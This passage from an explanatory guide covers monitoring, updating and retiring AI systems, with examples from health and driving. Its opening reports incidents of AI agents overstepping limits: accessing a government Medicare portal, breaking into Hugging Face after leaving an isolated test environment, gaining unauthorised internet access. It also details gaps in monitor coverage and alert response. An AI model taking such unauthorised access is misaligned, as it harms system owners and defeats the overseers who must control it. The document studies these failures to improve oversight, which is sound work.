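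OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the government's own systems had not detected the agent's access, and that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed it might never have come to light without the email. He said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, but now thinks it is better to inform people with partial information.

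Detection has since become much faster, at least in the cases OpenAI has described. In July, during an internal security test, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's monitors for such behaviour were off during the test. Fortune (2026) reports that the models also lacked the safeguards OpenAI uses in its public products, and behaved worst when they had plenty of time and a task that might be impossible. When OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitors, the monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the break-in.

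The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI ran it itself, on an incident that had prompted the improvements. A real case in September is better evidence. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training gained internet access it should not have had, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has also built a control that stops further model output within 35 seconds of a command. OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

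Fast alarms don't help with activity that nobody monitors. Google DeepMind proposes measuring coverage and response time as well as the ability to detect bad behaviour. Coverage has been the weak point at its two rivals. Help Net Security reported in June that OpenAI said it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. But the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research tested the system and found that about 10% of the coding traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found.

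Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its internal traffic, and the traffic sampled this way included the incidents from its own security tests. At that rate, each incident has a 1 in 500 chance of being sampled, and about 1,500 incidents would be needed for a 95% chance of sampling at least one. METR also found that Anthropic's human review ran days late.

Monitoring can also fail if people don't respond to alarms in time. At the end of October, OpenAI's alerts to human responders worked only during office hours, except for its most advanced training, and were switched off for internal coding traffic. An alarm at 6 p.m. on a Friday could therefore go unanswered for more than 60 hours.

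Outside testing found most of these gaps, which is a good reason to do more of it. In November, OpenAI gave METR and three other organisations access to its internal models and systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In METR's earlier reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, however, the companies could remove material they considered confidential before publication.

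### Privacy, and models the provider cannot see

OpenAI could find the Medicare access in August because it had kept records of its own tests since June. If it had deleted them after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone by late July. Customers' conversations are harder to keep, because they may contain medical details, business secrets or confessions. Many business customers choose a provider partly because it promises not to store or read what they send.

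Providers and deployers can reduce this conflict but not eliminate it. Software can check every exchange and save only the flagged ones for people to read. A deployer can keep the full text on its own computers and send the provider only counts and examples with names removed. For agents, it makes sense to keep the record of actions longer than the conversation. A list of which systems an agent contacted, when, and with whose permission would be enough to begin an investigation, and usually contains much less private information, though web addresses and file names can identify people too.

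The deployer should also keep a small random sample of unflagged exchanges, with users' knowledge. If the law or a contract rules that out, the deployer has to depend more on tests with invented conversations and on limits that software enforces.

When a developer publishes a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can run the model on their own computers. The developer does not see those users' conversations, and the users can remove the classifiers or retrain the model to ignore its safety training. The developer also cannot withdraw the model. OpenAI replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o in about a day, but the developer of an open model can only publish a better version and ask people to switch.

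The developer can still collect reports, test popular modified versions, and watch for public signs of misuse. Companies that rent out computers to run the model may see some activity. Most of the monitoring falls to the deployer, who also gains some advantages. A hospital running an open model can keep every record in the building, and the model won't change unless the hospital changes it. But if the hospital doesn't monitor the model, no provider is doing so either.

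### What frontier developers must report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, while developers of the most capable general-purpose models, often called *frontier developers*, have separate duties. The Act requires those whose models pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice explains how to do so. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

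| Rules | Incident | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
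| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting such incidents. OpenAI presents the framework as its response to the California law and the EU code. California also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

Each of these deadlines begins only when the developer knows about the incident, so none would have helped in the 54 days before OpenAI found the Medicare access. They might have shortened the 29 days between that discovery and Australia hearing about it. If the access counted as a serious breach under the EU code, a report was due by 17 August, more than three weeks before Australia heard. But that report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, and the code would not have required OpenAI to tell the portal's owner.

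California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare access probably meets none of these conditions. California still sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

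Outside these rules, disclosure is voluntary. Outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been writing to a German wiki, which Fortune (2026) says the company had apparently decided not to disclose. OpenAI then said in September that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing incidents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. On 16 September, it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports.

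Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, counted 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclosure. Only 12% of the disclosures identified the exact model and version, so another company using the same model often could not have known that the warning applied to it. The count excludes undisclosed incidents, so the true number is probably higher. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome.

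### Extra checks for a health chatbot

A deployer in a sensitive field cannot leave monitoring to the model provider, which doesn't know the outcomes, such as what happened to a patient. For a health chatbot, the most important check is whether it passes urgent cases to a person.

Suppose a clinic's chatbot handles 1,000 conversations a day, five of which describe an emergency. With one threshold, it refers 95% of the emergencies and 2% of the other conversations to a nurse. The nurse gets about 25 referrals a day, which take two hours at five minutes each. The chatbot misses an emergency about every four days. With a more cautious threshold, it refers 99% of emergencies and 8% of the rest. It then misses one about every 20 days, and the nurse needs seven hours a day. Since a patient could die if the chatbot misses an emergency, the clinic should pay for the extra five hours or not offer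 the service.

The clinic also has to check that each patient reaches someone. The log should show when the chatbot made the referral and when a nurse replied. If nobody replies within two minutes, or the clinic is closed, the chatbot should give the emergency number and tell the patient that no nurse has seen the message.

Every week, staff can send the chatbot invented emergencies, some with spelling mistakes, some in other languages and some late in a long conversation. If it refers all 300 of 300 such messages, its miss rate on messages of that kind is probably below 1%, though real patients may describe their symptoms in ways the staff did not imagine. Staff should also test for flattery, for example with a message from a patient who feels better and wants praise for stopping their heart medicine.

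Clinicians should also read a random sample of conversations that the chatbot did not refer. Where patients have consented, the clinic can look for those who went to an emergency department within three days of using the chatbot, and read their conversations first.

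## Updating the model and its monitors, and taking it out of use

When a clinic's weekly test shows that its chatbot has started to miss emergencies, someone has to decide whether to repair the data the model receives, move a threshold, restrict the system's use, retrain the model, go back to an earlier version, or withdraw the system. Retraining is slow and creates a new model that nobody has yet shown to be safe.

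Engineers have had little help with this decision. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a model that does badly on one type of case. Its developers could collect more data, label that type separately, or stop claiming that the model is safe for it. The paper, from 2023, says that no guidance existed on how to choose. The evidence below is a reasonable starting point:

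| Action | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Repair the data feed | Values are missing, out of date or impossible, and the model does well again when someone corrects them |
| Move the threshold | The scores still rank sick patients above healthy ones as well as before, but too many or too few pass the threshold |
| Restrict use | The errors come mainly from one group, place or machine that the system can recognise |
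| Retrain | The data are sound, but the model ranks recent cases badly |
| Roll back | The decline began with a model update, and the old version does better on current cases |
| Withdraw | Nothing else makes the system acceptably safe, or nobody can afford to keep checking it |

Restricting use is often the best first step because it can take effect the same day and stay in place while staff look for the cause. It can also be the permanent solution. Picardi and colleagues point out that engineers can sometimes leave the model unchanged and narrow the use that the safety case covers.

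A rollback helps only if the update caused the problem. In Scotland, nobody had updated the AI when its recall rate jumped, so there was no better version to restore.

### How retraining can build in a fault

Suppose a sepsis model uses lactate, which tends to rise in the blood during severe infection. A software fault starts recording the lactate of every emergency department patient as zero. These patients have sepsis more often than patients on the wards, so a model retrained on the recent records learns to associate zero with high risk. It also does well in testing if the test records contain the same fault. The new model fails once the fault is fixed.

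Recent labels can be wrong too. In breast screening, some cancers that the AI and the readers missed will be found only years later. Last year's records list those women as healthy, so a model retrained on those records learns to repeat the mistakes. A similar problem arose when follow-up prevented hospital readmissions.

Another drawback of training only on recent cases is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a model loses what it learned from older ones. A sepsis model retrained only on data from a COVID-19 wave might do worse once ordinary surgery resumed. Picardi and colleagues note that developers mix old and new data to prevent this. Developers should also keep a separate test set that covers both periods, labelled by experts who did not see the model's output.

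### Releasing a new version

Take a breast screening AI that reads 2,000 mammograms a week and normally recalls 6% of the women. After the vendor retrains it, the release could go as follows:

1. Analyse the impact. Engineers go through the safety case and mark every piece of evidence that the new version might invalidate.
2. Repeat the affected safety work, including the tests of the whole model.
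3. Run the new version in shadow mode on live images.
4. Let it read a random 5% of the mammograms, while the old version reads the rest.
5. Go back to the old version if the new one breaks any of the limits that the screening service wrote down before step 4.
6. Release it fully, and watch it closely for the first few months.

Software can do some of the impact analysis. *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance* (Cheng, Doan and colleagues, 2022) adds tags to the safety argument and expresses each piece of evidence as a number or a logical formula. A query then highlights the evidence that a change has made invalid. The paper's example is a camera-based emergency brake on a factory vehicle. Picardi and colleagues expect people to do the analysis, because it requires understanding why each monitor exists. Engineers could use both methods, since a query can find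 an outdated test result but not an assumption nobody wrote down.

For the second step, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls for regression tests to show that a retrained algorithm performs as well as the old one. An overall score is not enough, because it can hide new errors. Suppose the old version missed 50 of 1,000 known cancers and the new one misses 40. Of those 40, 25 could be cancers that the old version found. Engineers should look at those 25 images before going further, because they may all come from one make of machine or one group of women.

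The limits for the fifth step might read as follows, with invented values:

*The new version reads 100 mammograms a week for four weeks. The screening office restores the old version the same day if the new one recalls 13 or more women in a week, or fails to read more than two images. Nobody may relax these limits during the trial.*

If the true recall rate is still 6%, a week will exceed the limit of 12 recalls by chance less than once in 100 weeks. If the rate has tripled to 18%, the first week will exceed the limit more than nine times out of ten. By the end of that week, the fault will have caused about 12 extra recalls, compared with 240 if the vendor had released the new version to everyone.

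A small release is much worse at detecting missed cancers. At the rate in the London trial, the 400 women would have about three cancers in total. The release can therefore reveal gross faults, but evidence about small changes in sensitivity has to come from the labelled tests in the second step.

To be able to roll back an update, operators have to keep the old model, as OpenAI did with the earlier GPT-4o, along with its thresholds, monitors and data format. They also have to practise switching back.

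### What shadow mode cannot show

Shadow mode is safe because the model's outputs don't affect anything, but this also means it cannot show what effects they would have. A hospital can count the alerts a new sepsis model would have sent, but it cannot tell how many of them nurses would have ignored or whether earlier treatment would have helped anyone. The FDA treats shadow deployment as one option among several in its August 2026 discussion paper. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a range of options, from tests on past patient data to studies that follow new patients.

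The problem is greater for a system that controls its own movement. Suppose new driving software, running in shadow mode, would have braked a second earlier than the software in control. The car doesn't brake early, so nobody learns whether the vehicle behind would have hit it. All later input to the new software also depends on how the old software drove.

Shadow results can also favour the old version. If the old version flags a woman, she has further tests, which may confirm a cancer. If only the new version flags her, she may have no further tests, in which case a correct warning looks like a false alarm. Experts can review a sample of the cases on which the versions disagree, but the clinic has to act on any likely cancer they find, and the trial rules should set out how.

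### Carrying the safety case over to a changed model

Repeating all six stages of AMLAS, the York safety method, after every update would be thorough, but the cost could lead companies to put off useful improvements. Picardi and colleagues therefore propose *transfer assurance*, which keeps the parts of a safety case that a change does not affect. They took the idea from transfer learning, in which engineers fix some layers of a neural network and train the others on new data. The process has three stages:

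1. **Initial development.** Engineers build the model and its safety case. They look through the case for conditions that would invalidate it if they changed, create monitors for them, and record the reasons. For example, if a speech recogniser learned only from adult voices, it needs a monitor that detects other voices.
2. **Change analysis.** When a monitor raises an alarm or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess the effect on the safety case and write a change impact report. If the model needs retraining, they plan the retraining and the safety work together, so that as much of the case as possible stays valid.
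3. **Redevelopment.** Engineers retrain the model, repeat the affected parts of AMLAS, update the safety case and rebuild the monitors.

If a road sign detector had to learn a new type of sign, engineers would have to show that the new images are suitable and accurately labelled, but they might not need to examine the old images again.

Reusing earlier evidence probably saves less work than the comparison with transfer learning suggests. Even if most layers stay fixed, the retrained ones could make the detector miss signs it used to find. Picardi and colleagues say that small changes in the data can have unpredictable effects, and that they did not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that learns incrementally. Engineers can reuse their evidence about the old data, but they should rerun the performance tests on the whole model.

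Many monitors depend on the old model and need rebuilding when it is retrained. Vardal and colleagues trained theirs using one classifier's measured accuracy in different amounts of haze and blur. If retraining lowered the accuracy in moderate haze from 72% to 65%, the old monitor would still report that the car could drive normally, though under the study's rule it should slow down when accuracy is below 70%. The boxes in the box method also need rebuilding, because they describe internal values that retraining changes. A rule about outside conditions, such as a fog limit, can stay the same if tests show that the new model works up to that limit.

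### When a safer controller makes the car less safe

Retraining a model can make its monitor less effective, even if the monitor uses none of the model's internal values. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli demonstrated this in a driving simulator in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022). A neural network drove the car using cameras. A separate monitor, which used a laser scanner and no machine learning, applied the emergency brake if a crash seemed imminent.

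The team saved the network at five points in its training and tested each version on 2,400 trips with varying numbers of pedestrians and vehicles. Each trip first ran without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the trip with the monitor on, but let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard.

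The table compares the second and fifth versions, using averages calculated from the published rates:

| Per 1,000 km | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without the monitor | 603 | 418 |
| Crashes the monitor prevented | 449 | 244 |
| Crashes with the monitor on | 154 | 174 |

Further training made the network much safer when it drove without the monitor, but with the monitor, the car crashed 13% more often than before. The monitor prevented about three-quarters of crashes with the network's second version but only 58% with the fifth.

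The fifth version had 205 fewer crashes that the monitor could prevent, but 20 more that it could not. Those 20 additional crashes made the monitored car less safe. The reduction of 205 did not improve its safety, because the monitor would have prevented those crashes anyway.

An engineer who tested the two parts separately would have missed this. Applying the monitor's old success rate to the fifth version gives an estimate of about 107 crashes per 1,000 km, 39% below the actual figure.

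The simulated car was far worse than any real one, crashing about every two kilometres without the monitor, and false alarms could not cause crashes in the simulation. Terrosi and colleagues offer the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is. The fifth version with its monitor was still safer than the first. But the result means a safety case cannot assume that a better model makes the whole system safer, so engineers have to test the new model and its monitor together after every update.

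### Changes the FDA approves in advance

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A *predetermined change control plan* lets it seek approval for specific future changes when it submits the device. The plans are optional. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts:

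- a description of each planned change
- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, including the results it must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, which also considers the combined effect of all the changes

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the previous edition, advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test.

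One of the FDA's examples is software that highlights possible cancers in images taken with the help of a drug. Its plan allows retraining to make detection faster, as long as sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) stay above set levels. In the table, these levels are 92% for sensitivity and 88% for specificity. The table's middle row and all its numbers except the 20% are invented.

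| Change | Sensitivity and specificity | Inside the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining makes the software 20% faster | 93% and 89% | Yes. The manufacturer records the change and releases it without a new submission |
| Retraining makes it 40% faster | 90% and 91% | No, because sensitivity is too low. Releasing it would probably need a new submission |
| The software will work with a different dose of the drug | Any result | No, because the plan does not include this change. It needs a new submission |

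The best argument for these plans is that a repair can reach patients as soon as it passes the agreed tests, without waiting for another review. The manufacturer also has to set the pass marks before it knows the results, which makes it harder to excuse a disappointing model later. If the manufacturer follows the FDA's advice to describe each change and the current performance in the device's labelling, hospitals can also check whether a jump in recalls coincided with an update.

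A common worry is that small changes add up to a large one. If each version only had to come within one percentage point of the version before it, sensitivity could fall from 95% to 85% over ten updates that each passed. The FDA's approach guards against this by comparing each modified version with the original device. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for another device based on its similarity to this one, the FDA also requires a comparison with the version from before any changes under the plan.

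These rules address the worry well in principle, but they depend on good tests. With 200 cancers in the test set, a measured sensitivity of 92% could be almost four points too high or too low. A manufacturer that tries 20 candidate models on the same images and releases the best may also be choosing one that scored well by chance. Manufacturers need new test cases over time, and hospitals should repeat their local checks after each significant update.

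### When the supplier changes the model

A change plan is of little use to a manufacturer that doesn't know its product has changed. Many medical products rely on another company's AI, which that company may update after the product's release (National Law Review, *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*). The FDA is considering whether monitoring should cover this underlying model as well as the manufacturer's own, according to *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA's discussion paper also raises the idea of letting suppliers lodge a file about the underlying model with the agency. Such a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product is safe and effective (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

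Whoever builds on a supplier's model should therefore try to get these terms into the contract:

- The supplier provides a fixed, numbered version and does not alter it without agreement.
- It gives at least 90 days' notice before replacing or retiring a version, and both versions stay available during that time.
- It describes each change, including changes to filters and standing instructions, which can alter the answers even if the model stays the same.
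- If an urgent security fix can't wait, it tells customers the same day.
- It reports serious faults that other customers have found.
- The customer can leave without a penalty if a new version fails its safety tests.

A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get all this, and a contract cannot prevent a mistake, but the customer can still run its own check. Suppose the clinic sends its chatbot the same 200 test messages every night and normally gets about four wrong answers. If the errors are independent, an alarm set at 11 wrong answers will go off by chance about once a year. If an unannounced update raises the error rate from 2% to 8%, the alarm has more than a 90% chance of going off on the first night. The clinic can then restrict the chatbot before asking the supplier what happened.

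### Taking a system out of use

Switching a system off for the night requires less authority than withdrawing it for good. In the sepsis plan, any senior doctor or nurse on duty can turn off the alerts. The hospital's clinical safety lead could decide to withdraw them permanently, after hearing from the staff who would work without them. The provider should be able to withdraw the product from all its customers, and a regulator may be able to order it to. None of them should have to wait for the others to agree.

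A hospital can withdraw a system more easily if it has set the conditions in advance. For example, its rule could be to withdraw the sepsis model if the alerts have been off for 60 days and nobody has found the cause, if the vendor stops supporting the version, or if the hospital can no longer staff the monthly reviews. Without such a rule, a temporary pause can last indefinitely while the vendor keeps promising a fix.

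After a hospital takes a sepsis model out of use, it still has to detect sepsis. Nurses who can check every patient for a few nights may not be able to do so for a year, so a permanent replacement needs staff and a budget. A different vendor's model needs a local test before anyone relies on it. Staff may need retraining, since doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study found fewer growths without AI after they had become used to working with it. If no replacement is ready and the old system is unsafe, the hospital may have to treat fewer patients for a while.

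Other software may depend on the withdrawn model. A bed-planning program, for instance, might keep using the last sepsis score it received. The hospital should list every program and screen that uses the model's output, remove the old scores, and check the logs for continued requests to the model. If the system being withdrawn is a software agent, the hospital also has to cancel its scheduled tasks and close its accounts.

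Article 18 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. Withdrawing the system does not restart the period, so a provider that starts selling a system in 2028 and withdraws it in 2037 has to keep the documents for only one more year.

After a screening service withdraws its AI, it should keep the logs for at least the 39 months that missed cancers can take to appear, and longer if patients can still bring legal claims. It should also keep a working copy of the model, its thresholds and its monitors, because investigators cannot rerun a case without them. The service should set deletion dates for patient images and conversations, and suspend deletion if an investigation begins.
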